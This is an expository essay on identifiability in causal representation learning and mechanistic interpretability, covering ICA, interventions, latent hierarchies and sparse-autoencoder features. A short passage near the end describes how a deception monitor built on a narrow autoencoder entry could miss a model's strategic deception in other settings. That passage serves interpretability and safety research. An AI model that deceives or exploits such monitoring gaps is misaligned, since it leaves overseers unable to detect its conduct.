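# Latent causes of data and features computed by a neural network: what identifying one says about the other

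## Two meanings of recovering the true features

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable when the available evidence and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, prove identifiability theorems about latent causes, the unobserved variables in the process that generated a dataset. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives gene expression as an example. A laboratory measures how active each gene is in each cell, and the latent causes are the biological processes that raise or lower the activity of whole groups of genes.

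Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the inside of a trained neural network. A network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers want to know what those numbers represent and how the network uses them, and they call the units they are looking for features. Nobody has a list of the right features, so the search resembles the search for latent causes, and researchers have borrowed its theorems. According to *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), the field increasingly adopts identifiability results and now regards identifiability as a prerequisite for interpreting learned features reliably.

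"The true features" can mean the variables that produced the data or the quantities the network computes from it, and a method can recover one without recovering the other.

### From causes to output

Take a photograph of two dice on a table, and a network whose task is to report the total number of spots. Before there was any photograph there were facts about the scene: the number on each die, where each die lay, the direction of the lamp. These are the latent causes, and z stands for the list of them. The light and the camera turn z into an image x, so that x = g(z), where the map g is the generator. The network's early layers turn the image into an activation h = f(x), the vector of numbers at whichever layer a researcher has chosen to study. The later layers turn h into an output, in this case a number from 2 to 12. In one line:

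z → x = g(z) → h = f(x) → output

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses the same chain for classifiers. The last step multiplies h by a matrix and converts the results into probabilities for the labels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle step as a chain of layers. The input is layer zero, and each later layer applies its own function to the previous layer's activation. A network with forty layers therefore has forty candidates for h, and a claim about "the features of the model" is often about only one of them.

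Researchers know far more about f than about g. The world determines g, and nobody can write it down for real photographs, but f comes from training, so anyone with the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can run it on any input and alter any part of it. Both maps are usually nonlinear. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) illustrates this for g with an elephant and a pink ball. When both causes are active, g produces a picture containing both objects, whereas adding the two separate pictures pixel by pixel produces a blur.

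Whether z exists is open to dispute. Klindt and colleagues concede that positing a generative process behind the data is somewhat controversial, comparing it to positing an ideal Platonic reality. They also offer a reading in which g runs the other way, from data to features, and argue that their theory works under either reading. The mathematics may well carry over, but on the second reading the "latent" variables are summaries of x, and finding them does not show what produced x. Assuming real causes is harmless for dice, but it is much less clear what the full list of causes would contain for a page of English prose.

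### Identifiable up to what

Someone rolls two dice and reveals only that they total 7. Six throws fit: 1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, and the same pairs with the dice swapped. These throws form an equivalence class, a set of answers that fit the evidence equally well. The total is identifiable because it is the same for every throw in the class, while the number on the left die is not, because it varies from throw to throw. Joshi and colleagues likewise define an identifiable quantity as one that is constant within an equivalence class and varies across classes.

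More evidence shrinks the class. If the person adds that the two numbers multiply to 12, only 3 and 4 remain, in either order, so the pair is identifiable up to reordering. Assumptions also shrink the class, but they are easier to overlook. The list of six throws depends on the assumption that each die shows a whole number from 1 to 6. Without it, infinitely many pairs add up to 7. A total of 12 would determine both dice exactly, but only because no die goes above 6.

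Theorems about latent causes have the same form. Since both the causes and the generator are hidden, exact recovery is generally impossible without assumptions, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) points out, and researchers aim for recovery up to a stated class. In the simplest case to interpret, component-wise identifiability, each recovered coordinate ẑ depends on exactly one true cause:

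ẑ_j = ψ_j(z_π(j))

Here π reorders the causes and each ψ_j is an invertible change of scale. For example, a model might recover a die's distance from the left edge in inches instead of centimetres, and list it second instead of first. Linear identifiability is weaker because it allows ẑ = Az for an unknown matrix A. The two recovered coordinates might then be the sum and difference of the die's horizontal and vertical positions, which preserve all the information although neither is one of the causes. Block-wise recovery keeps groups of causes separate but lets the causes within each group mix.

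How much ambiguity is tolerable depends on how the recovered variables will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier can tolerate linear mixing, but that editing a model's knowledge requires recovering each variable separately.

### One word, several objects

In an appendix on terminology, Joshi and colleagues explain that causal representation learning and mechanistic interpretability use the word "feature" differently. Researchers in causal representation learning assume that ground-truth factors causally generate the observations, and ask whether those factors can be recovered. In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is typically any semantically meaningful information that researchers can extract from activations, with no strong assumption about the process behind the data. The appendix lists four objects that interpretability researchers call features: single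 neurons, directions in activation space, the entries of a learned dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and treat whether a given subspace means anything as a question that needs further evidence.

Other papers define features differently. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define them as the units of a network's representation that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors, and contrast this with the older machine-learning sense of an attribute of the input. Klindt and colleagues list "features" among the names for z itself. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it. An activation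 can meet one of these requirements and not the other. For example, whether it predicts that a picture contains an elephant depends partly on which pictures are in the dataset, but the effect of changing it on what the network does about elephants depends on the later layers.

We need separate names for three of these objects to discuss identifiability, and the dice example includes one of each. The number on the left die is a latent cause. It is a property of the scene and existed before any network processed the picture.

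A computed feature is a function of the input that the network calculates and its later layers use. For example, a network could output the total by counting the dark spots in the whole picture. The count would be a computed feature but not one of the causes in z, because the spots come from the two dice and the count only adds them up.

Such a network never computes the number on the left die, although that number is a cause of the picture. Zhou and Klindt's model covers this case. In one of their two settings, the label depends on z only through a compressed measurement A*z, where the matrix A* can have fewer rows than there are causes. For the dice, A* would need a single row, with a 1 for each die and a 0 for the lamp and everything else. Training then rewards the network only for getting the sum right. h can still contain information about the other causes, because the image contains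 it and the training objective does not penalise information that the last step ignores. A researcher might read the left die's number off h even though no later layer uses it.

The remaining object is the dictionary code s, which comes from a sparse autoencoder: a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. An encoder turns h into a long vector s, and a decoder rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, the columns of a matrix D, with the entries of s as coefficients. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many activations of

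‖h − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients and pushes most of them to zero, and λ controls how strongly. Barez and colleagues explain that designers typically also fix the length of each column of D, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and stretching the columns, with no real gain in sparsity. The vector s is commonly 2 to 16 times as long as h, but only a few entries are active for any one input; designs that set the number directly often allow between 32 and 150. This design is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks pack more features into an activation than it has dimensions. After training, researchers look at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and give the entry a name.

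Neither z nor the larger network's output appears in that formula, so a code is whatever helps to describe h in few terms. With the dice, one entry might switch on only for double sixes because it describes those pictures in few terms, even if no later layer does anything special with double sixes. Barez and colleagues report that, in language models, an entry that seems to stand for "starts with S" can stay off at the word "short", because a separate entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. This gap comes from the sparsity penalty, which favors one active entry over two, and not from a change in the language model. A feature's name can also mislead, as the title *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) illustrates.

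In *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, researchers at the safety organisation Apollo Research make this distinction between "features of the activations" and "features of the model". It is hard to tell from the codes alone which kind an entry is. Without a known right answer, according to *Sparse Transformer* (2026), nobody can verify whether the entries are genuine features or artifacts of the reconstruction.

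### Where the randomness is

For a fixed input and fixed weights, h is deterministic. The same photograph gives the same vector every time, apart from rounding differences that some hardware introduces in the last digits. A chatbot can answer one question in several ways because each next word is drawn at random after the last layer has finished, but the activations for a given text don't change. For this reason, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats networks as deterministic causal models and leaves probability out of its theory.

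The activations h vary across a dataset only because the inputs x vary. Similarly, a device that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit gives widely varying readings over a year only because the temperature varies. A sparse autoencoder learns from the averages, spreads and correlations that this variation in the inputs produces in the activations.

Statistical models of activations often look different. When Barez and colleagues define identifiability for sparse autoencoders, they suppose that activations arise as

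h = D\*z\* + ε

with a true dictionary D\*, true coefficients z\* and an added term ε. (Their z\* corresponds to the codes s, not to the causes of the input. The two literatures use one letter for different targets.) In a model of laboratory measurements, ε would have an obvious source, an instrument that errs independently of whatever it measures. A trained network running on a fixed input contains no such instrument. There ε can only be the part of h that the dictionary leaves out, and that part is an exact function of x, like everything else in h.

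A theorem about data x = g(z) applies to activations only if its assumptions, some of which concern noise, still hold when h replaces x. Joshi and colleagues ask whether the assumptions hold in practice and whether the resulting equivalence class is good enough for the task.

Suppose that a theorem did apply to the dice network, and that a method recovered the number on each die from h, separately and correctly. We would learn something about the photographs and about the information h retains, but not whether the network ever treats the dice one at a time. Finding the spot count instead would show how the network reaches its answer without showing that there were two dice.

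## Latent causes of data and the assumptions that identify them

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the simplest version of the search for latent causes. It assumes that the causes z₁, …, zₙ are statistically independent and tries to recover them from the observations x = g(z) alone. In the usual example, two people are talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, and the aim is to recover each voice separately.

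This works if each recording is a weighted sum of the voices. Moran and Aragam give the classical result that when x = Bz for a matrix B, and the causes are independent and non-Gaussian (their values don't follow the bell curve), the data determine B up to the order and scale of its columns. The result fails if two of the causes are Gaussian. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that if g can be any invertible nonlinear function, the problem has no unique solution, even with non-Gaussian causes. Many later theorems about latent causes are ways around their result.

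### Two sets of causes for one dataset

Take two independent causes, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

z̃₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z̃₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The new variables are also independent standard Gaussians, because a rotation doesn't change distances. Let g̃ be the generator that first undoes the rotation and then applies g. Every data point x has two explanations, g(z) and g̃(z̃), but z̃₁ is an equal mixture of both original causes. The two models produce the same data with the same probabilities, so collecting more data doesn't help distinguish them.

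If the causes are non-Gaussian, rotating them makes them dependent. But with a nonlinear generator, one can transform each cause separately into a Gaussian variable, rotate the Gaussian variables, and then reverse the original transformations. The resulting variables are independent and have the same distribution as the causes, but each one mixes all the causes. A linear generator can't absorb these nonlinear transformations, so linear ICA can still identify non-Gaussian causes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that for any two or more independent causes with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve their distribution while making every new variable depend on every original cause.

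The same researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets whose true causes they knew. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true causes. In four of the datasets the causes determined the image exactly, so a noise-free generator isn't enough to fix the problem. Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of recovering the causes in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method's assumption about that structure has to be true of the data.

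Allowing the causes to influence one another makes the problem harder. The standard description is a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and a random input of its own:

z_j := f_j(parents of z_j, u_j)

The term u_j is exogenous noise, independent of the other noise terms, and stands for whatever the parents don't explain. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) point out in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* that all the randomness in such a model comes from these terms. Substituting each equation into the next expresses every cause as a function of noise alone, z = r(u), so x = g(r(u)). The noise terms are therefore the independent sources of an ICA problem, with the same lack of uniqueness. Even someone who recovered them would still have to separate r, which describes how the causes affect one another, from g.

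### Variation between times or groups

Suppose the data were recorded in two periods. The two Gaussian causes both have variance 1 in the first period, and the variance of z₁ rises to 4 in the second. The rotated variables are still independent in the first period, but in the second their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A researcher who requires the causes to be independent within each period can therefore reject the rotated model. If only the averages had changed between the periods, the rotated variables would have stayed independent in both, and the researcher could not have rejected the rotated model.

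Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their data follow

x = g(z) + ε

where ε is measurement error, independent of z and with a known distribution. They also observe something else about each data point, such as a class label or the time. Given that label, the causes are independent, and each follows an exponential-family distribution (a class that includes the Gaussian) whose parameters depend on the label. Write T(z) for the list of statistics that those parameters control. For a Gaussian cause whose mean and variance both change, the list contains z and z², so k = 2 statistics per cause.

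The main conditions are that g never sends two different z to the same point and that the label changes the parameters in enough different ways. With n causes, this takes at least nk + 1 values of the label, so two such Gaussian causes need five. Any two models that fit the data equally well must then satisfy

T(g⁻¹(x)) = A T̃(g̃⁻¹(x)) + c

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector c. This is linear identifiability of the statistics, not yet of each cause. Under further smoothness conditions, having two or more statistics per cause shrinks A until recovery is component-wise, with one true cause behind each recovered variable. A single statistic also suffices if it is not monotonic, as with z². For Gaussian causes whose means alone change, the matrix can't be removed, as the rotation example suggests. In a simulation with five causes and 40 time segments, the method recovered the causes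 with a mean correlation above 0.95, while three methods that ignored the segment labels failed.

The measurement error does little harm here because its distribution is known. The characteristic function of a random variable is the Fourier transform of its distribution, and for a sum of independent variables these functions multiply. Dividing the characteristic function of x by that of ε therefore gives the characteristic function of g(z), which determines the distribution of g(z). The theorem requires the characteristic function of ε to be nonzero almost everywhere so that this division is possible. The division removes the error from the distribution but not from any single measurement, so with noisy data a researcher obtains probabilities for z rather than its value. The theorem also covers ε = 0. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew a claim that it extends to discrete observations,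 after finding an error in that proof.

### Interventions on the causes

Recovering the causes doesn't show which of them influences which. Any joint distribution of two variables factorises as p(z₁)p(z₂|z₁) and as p(z₂)p(z₁|z₂), so it is compatible with a causal arrow in either direction. Causal graphs that imply the same independences, as these two do, form a Markov equivalence class.

Experiments can distinguish between latent-cause models that fit observational data equally well. An intervention here changes a latent cause in the world, for example when a laboratory disables a gene and so alters a biological process. A perfect intervention also removes the influence of that cause's parents in the causal graph. Moran and Aragam report a 2023 theorem by Buchholz and colleagues, which assumes that the causes depend on one another linearly, with Gaussian noise, and that the generator is nonlinear,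 differentiable and one-to-one. Under these assumptions, observational data and data from a perfect intervention on each cause separately are together enough to determine the causal graph and, component-wise, every cause.

A two-variable case shows how interventions reveal which latent variables have no parents. Let z₁ = u₁ and z₂ = az₁ + u₂, with both noise variances equal to 1. The precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, has rows (1 + a², −a) and (−a, 1). An intervention that changes the variance of z₁ alters only the top left entry, so the difference between the two precision matrices has rank one. A perfect intervention on z₂ changes the other entries too. If c is the new inverse variance of z₂, the difference has rows (a², −a) and (−a, 1 − c). Its determinant is −a²c, which isn't zero, so the rank is two. A researcher can therefore recognise a variable with no parents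 by its rank-one difference, and can work down the graph by finding such variables repeatedly. Buchholz and colleagues show that this pattern also determines a nonlinear generator up to a linear map, after which an earlier result for linear generators completes the identification.

Even with a linear generator, recovering the graph requires at least one intervention on every latent cause. If the interventions only weaken the influence of the parents, the data determine which causes are ancestors of which, but not the individual arrows, unless the graph is also sparse. Some theorems that do not assume linear equations require two perfect interventions per cause.

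### Restrictions on the generator

A researcher with a single dataset and no labels can still rule out rotations by assuming something about g. In the gene-expression example, suppose that each biological process has at least two genes that respond to it alone. Statisticians call these anchor features. In a rotated model, both new variables would affect those genes, which would break the assumption.

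Moran and Aragam explain that in the linear case, the anchors don't have to be known in advance, because they can be identified from their covariances. The causes may be correlated, as long as each cause's variance is larger than its covariance with any other cause. A nonlinear version by Moran and colleagues (2022) recovers the causes component-wise, under further conditions on g and on the covariance of the causes. The anchor assumption is plausible for questionnaires, where psychologists write several questions about one trait. It is less plausible for pixels, because the brightness of a single pixel can depend on the object, its position and the lamp.

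### Hierarchies of hidden causes

In a latent hierarchy, hidden variables cause other hidden variables, and researchers observe only the lowest level. Answers to a questionnaire, for example, might depend on traits such as agreeableness, which depend on something more general. The counterpart of an anchor feature here is a pure child, which is a variable with no parents other than the hidden variable, or set of hidden variables, in question. It may itself be hidden.

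Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, assume that every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus its own independent noise. Suppose four answers depend on one trait L, so that Xᵢ = bᵢL + uᵢ. The covariance of two different answers is bᵢbⱼVar(L). The covariances of X₁ and X₂ with X₃ and X₄ form a matrix with rows (b₁b₃, b₁b₄) and (b₂b₃, b₂b₄), multiplied by Var(L). One row is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has rank one, and one hidden variable is enough to account for the covariances between the two pairs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*, explain that the rank is useful because it can be computed from the answers alone, whereas testing whether the answers are independent given L would require measurements of L.

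For this method, a single hidden variable needs two pure children and two further neighbours in the graph. A group of k hidden variables that can't be told apart needs k + 1 of each, and there are further conditions on how such groups overlap. Huang and colleagues also assume rank faithfulness, meaning that the covariances satisfy a rank constraint only if the graph implies it for every choice of weights. They prove that, as the amount of data grows, their algorithm finds the number of hidden variables, their positions in the graph and the Markov equivalence class of the whole graph. The algorithm doesn't recover each person's level of a trait.

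If the noise is non-Gaussian, data from a linear model can also reveal the direction of causal arrows. *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs* (2020) builds on a test that regresses one variable on another and checks whether the residual, the part left unexplained, is independent of the predictor. Let X and N be independent coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let Y = X + N. Regressing Y on X leaves N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y leaves (X − N)/2, which depends on Y because it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The residual is therefore independent of the predictor only when the effect is regressed on the cause. If X and N were Gaussian, it would be independent in both regressions.

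Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Linear Non-Gaussian Latent Hierarchical Structure*, applied a generalised form of this test to hierarchies. They show that the measured variables determine the whole graph if the model is linear and non-Gaussian and has a minimal latent hierarchical structure. Later accounts differ on how many parents this structure allows a variable to have. Huang and colleagues say only one, but Kong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*, say the method can handle triangles, in which one variable has two parents.

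Kong and colleagues do not assume linearity, and they also recover the hidden variables themselves. They assume that every hidden variable has at least two pure children and that no variable is an ancestor of another variable with which it shares a parent. Their strongest condition is that every hidden variable and every exogenous noise term must be a differentiable function of all the observed variables together. They also require each influence to vary enough across its range and each arrow to have some effect. Under these conditions, the data determine the graph, including the direction of each arrow, and every hidden variable up to an invertible map. This recovery is block-wise because a hidden variable can be a list of several numbers.

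The proof splits the data into two parts,

v₁ = g₁(z, s₁) and v₂ = g₂(z, s₂)

where z affects both parts and s₁ and s₂ affect one each. If v₁ and v₂ together determine z, s₁ and s₂, then under the conditions above any model of this form that matches the data recovers z without mixing in the other two. To climb a hierarchy, the algorithm takes one observed variable as v₁ and all the others as v₂. What they share is the parents of v₁. The algorithm then treats recovered parents as data and looks for their parents.

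In simulations of this two-part model, the recovered variable accounted for 83 to 93 per cent of the variation in the true one, compared with 67 per cent for an earlier approach that assumes each part alone determines z. Kong and colleagues also analysed a personality test with six questions for each of five traits and about 19,500 responses per question. The algorithm grouped questions by trait, as the test's designers intended, although it left some questions out. It also placed conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism close together at the next level, but the correct structure at that level is unknown. Answers on a five-point scale can't fully determine a continuous trait, so the theorem's conditions can't hold exactly for this dataset.

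Their other real dataset consists of handwritten digits. They took two random crops of each image and made two random rotations of each crop, which gave four views. A pretrained image network then reduced each view to 64 numbers, and the algorithm used these to correctly pair the views that came from the same crop. The algorithm ran on a network's output, but the views differed because of the random cropping and rotation applied before the network ran.

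### Four jobs for randomness

"Noise" has several roles in these theorems. One is to supply the independent sources, which are the causes themselves in ICA and the exogenous terms in a structural causal model. Recovering the exogenous terms can also reveal the causal graph, because if x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ is independent of the noise in x₂ but not of its own noise. Khemakhem and colleagues used this on brain scans of the hippocampus to estimate which regions influence one another.

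Noise also keeps a child variable from being an exact function of its parent. The precision matrix in the intervention example exists only if neither cause is an exact linear function of the other. One step of Kong and colleagues' hierarchy algorithm merges recovered variables that perfectly predict each other, since they are usually duplicate estimates of one parent. If a hidden variable were an invertible function of its only parent, this step could not distinguish the variable from its parent.

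The connection with faithfulness is less direct. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph. A good thermostat violates it because cold weather both cools a house and turns up the heating, and these effects cancel so well that the indoor temperature looks independent of the weather. Dong and colleagues defend rank faithfulness by arguing that it fails only for a set of parameter values with zero volume, since the weights would have to cancel exactly. This is reasonable when nothing has tuned the weights and every variable has its own noise. But the parameter values with zero noise variance also form a set of zero volume, so the argument doesn't cover models in which some variables are fully determined by their parents.

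Finally, noise can be measurement error, which carries no information about the causes and has to be removed. Khemakhem and colleagues divide it out. In the rank method, errors that are independent across answers don't contribute to the covariances between them, so the method doesn't require knowing how the errors are distributed.

| Theorem | Independent sources | Child differs from parent | Faithfulness | Measurement error |
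| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear ICA | Needed, non-Gaussian | No arrows between causes | Not needed | None |
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Needed, given the label | No arrows between causes, given the label | Not needed | Optional, with known distribution |
| Interventions (Buchholz and colleagues) | Needed, Gaussian | Needed | Not used in the rank argument | Not needed |
| Anchor features, linear | Causes may be correlated | Needed, through the covariance condition | Not needed | Allowed |
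| Huang and colleagues | Needed, but not recovered | Needed | Needed, for ranks | Allowed |
| Xie and colleagues | Needed, non-Gaussian | Needed | Needed in some form, to read a graph from independence tests | Allowed |
| Kong and colleagues | Needed, and recoverable from the data | Needed | Weaker: each arrow must make a difference | Only if recoverable from the data |

A theorem can assume that the data are a noiseless function of the causes and still require the causes to be random. Linear ICA, for example, assumes that x = Bz exactly, but z has to vary. The nonlinear hierarchy theorem similarly requires the data to be an exact, invertible function of the inputs, once those inputs include every exogenous term. Khemakhem and colleagues require g to be one-to-one but allow noise to be added to its output.

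The linear hierarchy theorems don't require an invertible generator. A model with m answers and n hidden traits, each a single number with its own independent noise term, has m + n noise terms but only m observed numbers. If the noise is continuous, the answers can't determine all the noise terms, so the model violates the information condition of Kong and colleagues. The rank method can still find the model's graph, because computing the covariances between answers doesn't require recovering the noise in each one.

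## Features that a network computes and whether they are unique

Theorems about latent causes assume that some list z produced the data, so the only open question is whether the data determine z. It is less clear what counts as a computed feature. The network must calculate the feature and later layers must use it, but this definition doesn't include a way to check either condition. Three checks are common, and each gives a wrong answer in some simple case.

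### Decoding, intervening and simplifying

The easiest check is decodability, which counts as a feature anything a researcher can calculate from a layer's activations h with a simple formula, usually a weighted sum called a linear probe. Suppose an untrained layer multiplies the pixels x by a random invertible matrix W, so that h = Wx. Any weighted sum of pixels, cx, equals cW⁻¹h, so a linear probe can recover it exactly. By this check, the layer computes the brightness of every patch of the picture, the difference between any two patches, and infinitely many other quantities. Barez and colleagues write that probing studies from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but caution that researchers still have to consider what they can conclude from its presence.

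A stricter check is to intervene, counting something in h as a feature if changing it changes the output in the expected way. Suppose that one layer of the dice network holds two numbers, the spot count T and the number L on the left die, and that later layers output T and ignore L. Define u = L and v = T − L, which equal the numbers on the left and right dice in every photograph. For a photograph of a 2 and a 3, setting u to 6 while holding v at 3 gives L = 6 and T = 9, so the network outputs 9. It behaves exactly as if it added the two dice, although it only counts spots. The intervention works because changing u while holding v fixed also changes T.

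*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a related dispute about interventions. Makelov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an intervention can activate dormant pathways, which carry no signal on ordinary inputs, and that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation can still be used to predict and control what the network does. Interventions can also miss a feature. If a network keeps two copies of the spot count and outputs the larger one, setting just one copy to zero does not change the output.

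The third check applies to the whole model. Researchers at Apollo Research suggest drawing each candidate feature as a node, with arrows from the features that help compute it, and choosing the decomposition that gives the simplest graph. This works well for the spot counter, because the graph is simpler without L. But the graph with the fewest arrows has a single node that computes the total directly from the picture. To exclude that graph, we have to limit how much one node may compute, and which features count as right then depends on the limit.

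Even with a limit, the simplest graph may not be unique. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, p and q, each a weighted sum of all the pixels, and the next step outputs p² + q². Rotating the two numbers by 45 degrees gives (p − q)/√2 and (p + q)/√2, whose squares have the same sum. The rotated graph has as many nodes and arrows as the original. The same symmetry makes Gaussian causes impossible to recover, but here the ambiguity remains even though a researcher knows every weight in the network.

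### Features of the activations

The Apollo researchers use the graph definition to criticise methods, such as sparse autoencoders, that decompose one layer's activations in isolation. They think these methods tend to find features of the activations, meaning the set of features that describes the activations most briefly. An activation is a transformed input, so it inherits statistical patterns from whatever produced the input. A finite network can use only some of these patterns, and the activations alone don't show which. The researchers support their argument with four examples.

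In the first example, a network computes a function of two numbers. In the dataset, the numbers always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as unrelated. Suppose the second number is always the square of the first, and the network adds them. The network would add 2 and 3, which are not on the curve, just as well as 2 and 4, which are. But a researcher who studies the activations will find the curve and may mistake it for something the network has learned.

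In the second example, the network does use the curve, which runs through a ten-dimensional activation space. A sparse autoencoder with 500 entries covers it with 500 short segments, only a few of them active at a time. The network itself might divide the curve among 100 directions, more coarsely than the autoencoder over most of its length but much more finely in a few places that matter for the output. Most of the entries and directions would then have no close counterpart in the other set. Real networks contain curves like this. For example, an autoencoder trained on the first activations of the language model GPT-2 small finds a set of entries that cover a curve for a word's position in the text.

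Suppose a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four entries could learn blue, red, square and circle, or it could learn one entry for each kind of object. If the network's directions for the two colours and two shapes are perpendicular and have length 1, both dictionaries can rebuild every activation exactly. The first needs two coefficients of 1 for each object, with a penalty of 2λ, while the second needs one coefficient of √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The second penalty is smaller for any positive λ, so training pushes the autoencoder towards one entry for each kind of object.

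The last example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². Each neuron computes ReLU(ax + b), which is ax + b when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten. Later layers therefore depend on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. Nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from others, so a sparse autoencoder would probably return different ones.

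In a network this small, the output weights reveal the direction immediately. The Apollo researchers answer this objection with a larger case, where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. The ten-dimensional subspaces must overlap, and each may contain only one direction that later layers use. Because activations cluster around these subspaces, a dictionary would still contain many entries that seem to concern a particular subtask, and a researcher might not notice that anything was wrong.

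These thought experiments show that the two kinds of features can differ, but not how often they do in a trained language model. The Apollo researchers remark that the x² case seems easy to test.

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* raises the same worry and proposes a test. A person is given five real entries from a sparse autoencoder and five invented ones with similar properties, and must pick out the real ones without access to the dataset. This is possible in small artificial networks, because training visibly adapts the weights to the feature directions. The post also gives the hypothetical example of a language model trained on text that excludes Wikipedia. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia would probably find an entry for Wikipedia's citation syntax, even though that syntax was absent from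 the model's training data.

The practical danger is that a monitor will generalise badly. Suppose an autoencoder trained on records of strategy games finds an entry for strategic deception, but the deception comes from a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor built on the narrower entry would miss deception in other settings. The post concedes that this doesn't matter to someone who regards the entries as a convenient way to describe and steer activations and makes no claim about how the model itself represents the world.

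One reply to the Apollo researchers argues that weights cannot supply the information that activations lack. Someone who knows everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B still cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are, because the same weights could be safe on one problem and dangerous on another. A model that performs well must reflect some of its data's structure, but only the part that helps with its task. Neither its weights nor its activations reveal a concept that it should have but lacks.

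Naming a feature can require data. When a network computes x², for example, its weights pick out the direction that later layers use, but only the data can show that x is the side of a square and the output is its area. Finding features can require data too, because weights show that a pathway exists but only typical inputs show whether it is dormant. The Apollo researchers' suggestions include using weights, as well as activations or gradients from several layers at once, though they doubt that any public technique handles all their examples.

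### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If dictionary entries reflected what a network had learned, an untrained network should yield worse ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of three random versions. One was the model before training. In another, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and in the third they did the same but kept the trained word vectors.

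They also ran a control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token (a word or part of a word), even when the same token appeared again. To score the dictionaries, they sampled 100 entries from each. A language model wrote a description of each entry from the passages that activated it most, then judged whether marked tokens in other passages fitted the description. The score is the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

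For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. To produce describable entries, sparse autoencoders apparently need tokens with consistent vectors, but not a trained network.

Heap and colleagues suggest a mechanism. Suppose that the input is already a sum of a few active directions, x = Dz + ε, with a sparse list z and a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

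Wx = WDz + Wε

which is the same kind of sum with the dictionary WD in place of D. An autoencoder that found WD would have recovered z, the sparse causes of the input, from a layer with random weights. Whether this explains the results for whole transformers is open, since in other toy experiments random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser than before.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over distinct tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, most entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful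 structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in chess positions, whereas in language a rare word is often also a distinct concept.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

Training a sparse autoencoder again on the same network often produces different entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Because the order of the entries is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair entries one to one across the two autoencoders, maximising the average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights, and counted an entry as shared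 if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

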